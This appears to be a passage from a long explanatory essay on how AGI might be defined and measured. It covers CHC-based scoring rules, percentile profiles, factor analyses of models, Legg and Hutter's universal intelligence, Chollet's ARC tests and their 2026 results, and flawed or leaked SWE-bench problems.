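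Fourati also considers a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. The higher memory score raises the ordinary average only from 57% to 60%, but it more than doubles the coherence score, to about 54%. Such a large increase may be reasonable for memory, which a system needs for almost any long piece of work. But the formula treats every ability the same way. A deaf adult who scored zero for hearing and full marks for everything else would have an ordinary average of 90%, a coherence score below 40% and a geometric mean of zero. It would be absurd to conclude that this person has less general intelligence than the hypothetical model.

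The harsher rules are also very sensitive to how abilities are divided. McGrew's list has a single ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. If they had kept it as one, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for it, and the ordinary average of the resulting nine abilities would have been 61%. The geometric mean would have risen from zero to 54% on the same test results. Fourati shows the same problem within abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% for reasoning, but only 19% when a weighted geometric mean combines the parts of reasoning, because it failed one part worth a single point.

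Fourati defends the coherence measure partly by comparing it with other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to its coherence score of 24% than to 57%. GPT-4 shows a similar match on another benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. A perfect long-term memory would have raised GPT-5's coherence score greatly without making ARC-AGI-2 any easier for it.

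The verdict also depends on how the abilities are weighted. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also uses CHC but gives half the total to sensory and motor ability, so a system with neither could never score above 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to reward breadth.

Under all of these rules, a system gets 100% if it is perfect in all ten abilities and less if it falls short in any of them. Since Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for 100%, the choice of rule affects only how close other systems seem to be to AGI. It would affect which systems count as AGI if someone lowered the threshold to, say, 90%, which might be tempting because so few people would get 100%.

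### Percentiles instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues avoid a single total score. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, different from the CHC-based ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

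The AI and the representative sample of adults described earlier would both do private tasks for each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system at the 70th percentile for reasoning, for example, does better than 70% of the sample.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems. One falls below the median in at least one faculty, so they would expect it to struggle with some real tasks. Falling below the median would show that the system can't match the full range of human abilities, but not that it is less capable than a typical person. The earlier arithmetic about ten separate skills suggests that most people would probably fall below the median somewhere too.

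Their next example is above the median in all ten. They conclude that it would probably do well in many real situations. It might still be unable to do half of people's jobs, because workers are usually well above the median in the skills they are paid for. For example, slightly better than average planning and attention wouldn't be enough for a surgeon.

The last system reaches the 99th percentile in every faculty, so it can match almost anyone in the sample. But in a sample of 1,000 people, about ten would still do better in any given faculty, and the sample might not include an outstanding mathematician or novelist. Burnell and colleagues therefore want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a profile. They considered requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. They don't say which of the three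 profiles, if any, would make a system AGI.

A profile contains more information than a total. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with seven categories of mental task, found that models with similar overall scores had different strengths. But Burnell and colleagues must still combine many tasks into one score for each faculty. Their memory faculty includes knowledge of facts as well as memory of particular events. If an examiner averaged the two, a system that knew far more facts than any person but remembered nothing about yesterday could score above the median for memory. Burnell and colleagues mention statistical models that could produce better estimates than an average, but someone would still have to decide whether knowing facts can make up for forgetting events.

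The two proposals might also lead to different scores for a chatbot that keeps written notes on its users. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product and judge only how well it keeps track of information, so the notes should count. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give it less credit, since they don't regard looking things up in a database as a substitute for real memory. They suggest instead a component that continually adjusts the model itself to incorporate new experiences.

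Burnell and colleagues can't yet build complete profiles because many of the tests don't exist. They find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, four of the ten faculties. Useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but many good ones are public, so Burnell and colleagues say they are working with academic researchers to build new private tests.

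### Why the human map might not fit

CHC describes how people differ. Almost every adult can recognise a chair from an unusual angle, so this skill produces little variation in scores, and factor analysis will tend to miss it however important it is. Factor analysis can also group two skills together because the same people tend to learn both, even if the skills use different parts of the brain. So CHC does not necessarily describe how any one person's mind works, let alone how a language model works.

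Psychologists use a test item as a sign of something larger. A person who knows the word "lugubrious" has probably read widely and remembered a lot of it, so a short vocabulary test reveals a good deal about their other knowledge and abilities. A language model may have seen the word thousands of times in training. It can define the word correctly without having the other abilities that usually accompany a large vocabulary in people, so its answer is not good evidence of anything beyond knowing the word.

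To use a test on a new group, psychologists need measurement invariance, which *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) explains as the assumption that the test's answers relate to the underlying trait in the same way in that group. Researchers check this carefully even when both groups are people. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) points out that nobody knows which human traits AI systems have, or whether those traits affect their behaviour as they do in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that researchers should not treat a model's score as a measure of the human trait until they have validated the test again for models.

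Personality questionnaires provide the clearest evidence that the assumption can fail. People who agree that they are talkative usually disagree that they are quiet. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires by Meyer and colleagues, in which the correlation between such opposite scales was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in models, because models tended to agree with both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites another study in which factor analysis of models' answers did not find the five personality traits it finds in people. Ability tests are less vulnerable to this particular problem, because a model can't answer an arithmetic question correctly just by agreeing.

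But ability tests can also measure something different in a model than in a person. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models on a standard working memory task, in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to remember which boxes are worth opening. Language models don't carry information from one turn to the next on their own, so the researchers gave them a record of every previous move. This removed the part that people find difficult. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 without the record and 0.98 with it.

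Several models scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures, even though they had the full record. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, although the text contained no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to hold information in mind, while models struggle to use information they already have. A poor score on this test would therefore suggest a different weakness in a model than in a person.

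In the same study, however, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse on roughly the same tests and versions as people did, with a correlation about as high as between one person and another. The other eight models showed either no such similarity or the opposite pattern. Human tests may become more suitable for models as the models improve, but two models and eleven people are too few to establish this.

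### What factor analysis finds in models

Researchers can check the objection more directly by running factor analysis on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses this method and calls the analogy mathematical rather than cognitive.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks in 2024. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they expected to find several CHC abilities, including reasoning, mathematical knowledge, and reading and writing. Instead, they found one general factor that affected every benchmark and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor across 156 models, as did Krakauer in a much smaller sample.

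| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the strongest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The general factor in these studies accounts for more of the variation in scores than the 40% to 60% that is typical in people. This shows only that models which are better at one benchmark tend to be better at the others, not that they have general intelligence. If three models score 20, 40 and 60 in mathematics, and 2, 4 and 6 in music, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, although every model is terrible at music. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with the very uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

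Progress over time also strengthens the general factor, since a model from 2025 usually beats one from 2023 at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high. But models learn from much of the same internet text, and companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind. Both could make scores rise together even if the models used different abilities for each task.

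Krakauer found signs that the general factor is weakening. It explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that newer models specialise more, especially in long chains of reasoning. However, the later group had only four models, and he calls his results provisional. When he instead added models to the sample one at a time, the factor's share stayed above 90% on the same four benchmarks.

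After removing the general factor, he also found that competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science questions, while school arithmetic grouped with programming. Hendrycks and colleagues count both kinds of mathematics as one ability, so this result fits the objection that models' abilities cluster differently from people's.

This pattern is not very reliable, though. Removing a factor that affects five tests about equally forces the leftover scores to have an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The negative correlations between the two groups are therefore weak evidence that models trade one kind of skill for the other. The correlation between competition mathematics and science also fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next.

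None of these studies directly tests whether the ten CHC-based abilities exist in models. Their benchmarks consist mostly of text questions, mathematics and programming, with nothing on music or on remembering last week's conversation. Even a test of long-term memory could not have revealed a memory factor if every model scored zero, because factor analysis relies on differences between models' scores. So far, there is little evidence that models share the human structure of abilities.

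### A checklist instead of a map

One reply is that the list of abilities doesn't need to describe a model's inner structure. Remembering a customer's allergy is useful whether the system uses something like a human memory or a text file. Burnell and colleagues take this view. Their framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it, and they think some parts of human cognition probably won't be relevant to machines. On this view, the list is a checklist of functions, and psychology is useful for making sure that nothing important is missing.

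*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another advantage of borrowing the list. Psychologists drew it up before the argument about AGI began, so a company can't quietly drop the abilities its model lacks. The paper adds that the framework requires a system to cover many areas but not to cope with new conditions, which is a different ability.

The reply answers much of the objection. But if the list is only a checklist, an examiner can't assume that a few items reveal a whole ability, as they often do in people. Remembering a shopping list may show little about whether the system will remember how a client wants her accounts arranged, so the examiner has to test many more tasks. The human data also no longer justify having exactly ten abilities, or treating storage and retrieval as separate. Those become practical decisions, which have to be justified by what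 people want the system to do.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger claim than the checklist view requires, because they want to find out whether AI has the narrow abilities "that humans have". To support it, they would need evidence from models, which CHC's long record with people can't provide.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against assuming that an AI with a high score will be good at jobs, even though g predicts job performance well among people. They write that their measurement is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion", and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty affects performance in real work. To predict economic effects, they recommend tests of real tasks, such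 as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

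## Universal intelligence and learning efficiency as measures

Every test described so far is based on what people do, either in their jobs or in psychologists' tests. Other researchers have tried to define intelligence without a list of human tasks. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as success across every environment that a computer could simulate. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined it as efficiency at learning new skills.

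### A score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In chess, the actions are moves, the observations are positions on the board, and the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Their formula adds up an agent's results in every environment:

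Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| μ | One environment, including its rules for giving rewards |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect in μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ |
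| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |

The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone expects 10, although a more complicated formula also fits them and gives 58 next. An agent that assumes its environment is simple will do well under this measure.

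Suppose there are only three environments. An agent earns rewards in the first by pressing the same button every time, in the second by alternating between two buttons, and in the third by playing chess. A simple learning program learns both button games but can't play chess, while a chess program earns very little reward in the button games.

| Environment | Bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
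|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.325. The chess program scores about 0.038, and less than 0.001 of that comes from chess. Real descriptions would be much longer, but the effect is the same. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would have very low universal intelligence, below even a basic program that records which actions have led to reward before.

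Nobody can calculate an agent's true score, because nobody can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which of those will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer could get ever closer to the true score without anyone knowing how close it was.

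Legg and Hutter accept this because they intended a definition, not a test. They compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Nobody can fully check whether a sequence is random either, but statisticians have useful tests for patterns. An examiner could similarly generate environments at random, test the agent in each, and weight the results by the length of the program that defines each environment.

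The measure includes no human baseline, which is a harder problem for anyone interested in AGI. Legg and Hutter say that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing sensory input. The weights also don't depend on what people care about. Looking after a ward of patients takes a very long program to describe, so it would get almost no weight compared with the button games.

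### The reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, a general-purpose computer with its own language, before K has a definite value.

Suppose a different machine has chess built in, so that describing chess takes only one bit, while the button games take four and five bits. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. The learner now scores 0.08 and the chess program 0.51, so their order has reversed although neither program has changed.

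Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such reversals can be almost total. They start with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then construct an environment where an agent that starts with the action AIXI would take never gets any reward afterward, while an agent that starts with any other action gets the maximum reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

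Changing the machine can lengthen the shortest program by only a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines' languages. This hardly matters for predicting a long sequence, since it adds only a limited number of mistakes. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the bits are an exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight about a thousandfold. An agent may also be unable to recover from a mistake. If its first action traps it in a place with no rewards, being able to learn quickly doesn't help.

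The proof concerns the worst case, and Leike and Hutter call the machines they used unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already warned that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected little change among highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. That may be true of ordinary programming languages, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for which machines count as natural. Requiring the machine to be simple doesn't help much, because its simplicity has to be measured relative to another machine, which someone must also choose.

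Choosing a reference machine would not resolve every objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which their weights depend.

### No generality without a choice of tasks

Some choice of weights is unavoidable because all algorithms perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. This result is known as the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, an agent might see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the last. If all eight strings are equally likely, the rule "repeat the previous digit" is right half the time, and so is every other rule. Repeating the previous digit does better than chance only if strings whose last two digits match, such as 000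 and 111, are more common than strings whose last two digits differ, such as 001 and 110.

The theorem doesn't rule out AI that can learn everything people can. Chollet points out that the laws of physics make our universe a very special case, so giving every possible problem equal weight has little to do with real tasks. But one agent can be better than another overall only if some problems matter more or occur more often. Legg and Hutter give more weight to problems with short descriptions, OpenAI's charter gives more weight to problems people pay to have solved, and Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to ten human abilities.

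*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formally defines AGI relative to a specified set of tasks, the probability of each task, a way to score performance, and the resources the system may use. To count as AGI, a system must meet nine conditions, which include succeeding at most tasks, learning from earlier tasks, coping with small changes, and making good use of tools.

Majumdar's main conclusion, that the verdict depends on the distribution of tasks, is correct but follows almost immediately from the definition. The proof takes one task that a system does well and one that it does badly, and makes a separate test from each. With a pass mark between the two scores, the system passes one test and fails the other. Passing a test with only one task is little evidence of generality, and the proof doesn't check all nine conditions. A separate result is more useful. If a system has to do well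 however the tasks are weighted, its guaranteed average is only as high as its score on its worst task, because that task could have all the weight.

The paper's more dramatic claims go further than its proofs. One is that an "arbitrarily small" change in the task distribution can make a system stop being AGI. Suppose an AGI may fail up to 5% of tasks, and a system currently fails 1%. If less than 4% of the probability moves to other tasks, the system's failure rate stays below 5%, so it still counts as AGI. Only a system already at the limit could lose that status after an arbitrarily small change. The proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate.

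Majumdar also claims that a guarantee of robustness fails if a change, such as rewording the questions, makes the system worse at any tasks with a positive probability. But the definition allows performance to fall on a certain share of tasks, so the proof works only if that share is zero. If the share is 5%, for example, and rewording harms performance on 1% of tasks, the system still meets the condition.

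The boldest claim is that no computer program can reliably certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs compute. That theorem covers programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory. If the list of tasks is also finite, an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them, though this might take far too much computation. The paper's description of AGI timelines as "category errors" therefore applies at most to forecasts that don't specify the tasks and the conditions.

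### Skill and what it took to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that any measure needs a chosen range of tasks and argues that it should be the human range. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but can't survive on the surface of Venus, so human bodies are general only within limits. Human minds have limits too. People are good at finding short routes between a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

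Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks. Skill alone is a poor guide because developers can raise it by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. His definition therefore accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations were from anything it had met.

Suppose two programs learn a new card game, and each ends up winning 80% of its matches. Both start with 1,000 units of relevant information. The first gets another 9,000 units from practice, and the second gets only 1,000. The second program reached the same skill with 2,000 units in total instead of 10,000, so it learned five times as efficiently. Suppose a programmer then gives a third program 9,000 units of strategy advice, and it needs just 1,000 units of practice. It seems to learn as fast as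 the second program, but its total is 10,000 units because the programmer supplied most of the information.

Difficulty matters too. A program could win by remembering what to do if its practice included nearly every hand that came up in its matches. The same win rate would be much more impressive if the matches used hands unlike any in practice.

Legg and Hutter disagree that efficiency belongs in the definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. This is a good objection to counting brain size or computing power, but Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system uses information. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours agents that learn quickly from experience, since a slow learner loses rewards while it learns. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about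 Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it.

The information in the card-game example is easy to count because the example supplies the numbers. It is harder to count what people already know, and Chollet tries to limit this problem with tests that rely only on "core knowledge", which developmental psychologists believe humans have from birth or soon after. This includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects persist when out of sight, that some things act on purpose, and that small numbers can be added. A fair test would need no language, symbols or school knowledge, so no one would have much useful knowledge that others lacked.

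The training data of a language model trained on much of the internet covers thousands of games and puzzles. To measure the model's prior knowledge, a researcher would have to know what was in that data, how much of it the model retained, and how much of that helps with the test. Even if a particular puzzle is not in the data, many similar ones may be. In 2019 Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, a restriction that would exclude every large language model if read strictly.

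### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published a test of this kind, ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to other tasks shouldn't help. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

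Progress was slow at first. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying out huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by continuing to train its model during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then showed that models could do much better by reasoning at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models that don't reason this way still performed poorly in March 2026. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, scored Claude Opus 5 at 97.5% in July 2026.

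ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used tasks that combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 people without special training to make sure that every task was solvable, and people took about five minutes per task on average. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the tasks, and the grand prize required 85%.

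High scores on these tests no longer necessarily mean efficient learning. While the ARC Prize Foundation was checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning matched the digits 3 and 6 with green and magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model had evidently learned about ARC in training, though this doesn't prove it had memorised any answers.

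The foundation believes that models have been trained on puzzles like ARC's, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful ones. After millions of these puzzles, a private task may be new to the model but very similar to those it has practiced on. In Chollet's terms, the model has had enormous experience and the task has become easier, but the test score reflects neither.

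### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

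The test has 25 public games for demonstration and two private sets of 55 games each. The designers made the private games harder and gave them largely different mechanics so that practice on the public games would be less useful.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Six or more finished many of the games, but a typical person would probably fail some of them.

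Scoring depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks only the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two, as the human baseline. The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player. The foundation divides it by the AI's number of actions and squares the result to get the AI's score for that level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 40 gets about 6%. Official runs stop at five times the human baseline.

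An AI that beats the baseline can score above 100% on a level, up to a maximum of 115%. (The ARC Prize Foundation's printed formula would allow 132%, but its explanation gives 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on playing the games with a visual harness, also gives 115% in its formula for the official scorer.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total, so an AI that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays. The final result is the average over all games.

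The foundation chose actions because they are easy to count for both people and machines, and because blind trial and error takes many of them. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, the foundation hoped that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. But the count covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it measures experience during the game and leaves out what the model learned in training. It also leaves out thinking between moves, so an AI could write a program that imitates the game and try thousands of plans in it without losing any points.

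### From 0.50% to Astra's two scores

The best model at the test's release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If all 55 games had five levels, a model could score about 0.50% by playing the first level of four games as efficiently as the human baseline and completing nothing else. The first level is a tutorial, and even random actions sometimes solve it.

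According to the foundation, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by late July. The foundation's September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave Astra two scores from the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The foundation uses the Standard score for comparisons because that harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing context, the information a model has available as it works.

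| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Very different performances could produce the 62.7%. Astra would get this score if it completed every level but always took about 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on some levels and failed others that carried 37% of the weight. The 99.9% is easier to interpret. A game's score can't be higher than the weighted share of levels completed, so Astra must have completed virtually all of them, with about as few actions as a typical successful player.

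Context management could plausibly make such a large difference. A player in a long game has to remember, for example, that a certain key rotated a block forty moves ago, and a model that loses this information has to use more actions to rediscover it. AI testing in general faces the problem of whether to credit the model or the whole product with the improvement, but the foundation had specific reasons to be cautious about harnesses.

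In early tests, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that people had put their own understanding of particular games into the harness. It also predicted that the best general ideas would eventually become part of companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had. Astra did well across the whole private set used for testing, so OpenAI's features look more like a general improvement of this kind than advice about a few games. But success on all 55 games wouldn't rule out the possibility that a harness or a model suits this style of game in general.

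Scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. Models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar things. Alternatively, developers may have trained them on large numbers of similar games once the format was public, as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. The private games differ enough from the public ones to make this harder, but not impossible. Both explanations may be partly true. Under Chollet's definition, practice on similar games would make Astra's learning less efficient than its action count suggests.

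The ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI. This was consistent with its definition of AGI in the spring as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Games that people usually finish within 20 minutes can't show whether a system would learn a language or a trade that efficiently. The foundation also designs each new version of ARC-AGI to find things that people still learn more easily than AI. A near-perfect score means that ARC-AGI-3 no longer reveals such a gap under the conditions tested, though one may still exist.

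### Replacing AGI with speed of adaptation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues propose dropping the term "AGI" but keeping the emphasis on learning. They argue that human intelligence isn't general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, who plays much worse than an ordinary chess program. They think people seem general only because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

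Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention. Both points are reasonable. A brain with unlimited resources might be universal in principle, but a measure of actual intelligence has to reflect what an agent can do with the resources it has.

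Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to be better than a single general one, and argue that different AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

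Measuring speed of learning has a practical advantage over testing a fixed list of skills, because examiners can use new tasks once developers have trained on the old ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also see no need for a human baseline in most tests, since AI can improve far beyond it. But under their definition, AI must exceed humans at any task humans can do, so examiners must compare a system with humans to establish that it meets the definition. The definition also covers at least as many tasks as many of the AGI definitions they reject, but it allows the system to learn each task first.

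Measured learning speed depends on which tasks examiners choose. Suppose one system learns a new language in a day and a new laboratory technique in 30 days, while a second takes 10 days for a language and 5 for a technique. On a test of eight languages and two techniques, the first system averages 6.8 days per task and the second averages 9, so the first is faster. On a test of two languages and eight techniques, the averages are 24.2 days and 6 days, so the second is about four times as fast.

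Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human tasks to those with "utility", to exclude countless pointless ones, but they leave others to define utility and decide how important each task is. If importance means economic value, wages would again determine much of the result. If it means what a society agrees is important, examiners would need a way to establish that agreement. Examiners would also have to decide whether to measure speed in days, examples or computing power, how well a system must perform before it counts as having learned a task, and how to treat a system that already knew most of the task before the test began.

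## Whether a test score shows the ability it names

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks, the people to compare the system with and the rule for combining scores, a system that passes the test might still lack the ability, because its developer trained it on the questions or because it found the answers during the test. Another system might have the ability but fail because the answer key was wrong or it ran out of time.

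### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, became a standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source Python program. The AI reads the report and changes the program's code, which must then pass all of the problem's hidden tests. To choose the problems, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates.

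By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

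In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that the AI had no way of knowing. One problem called for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, and the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. A correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

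The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible and every other problem was sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would have almost no room to improve. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" option that wasn't clearly specified in the problem description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the program's developers had added this option around version 4.1, which suggests that the model had learned about the change in training.

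OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had given them away. The results show that the models had seen some of the problems before, but not how much this raised their scores.

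Flawed tests lower a model's score and leaks raise it, so 80.9% could be too low or too high as a measure of programming ability. Leaks help most on flawed problems, because only someone who has seen the original fix would know the function name the tests require.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. In eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could honestly score more than about 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

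One reason is that some broken tests are too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find this fault, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

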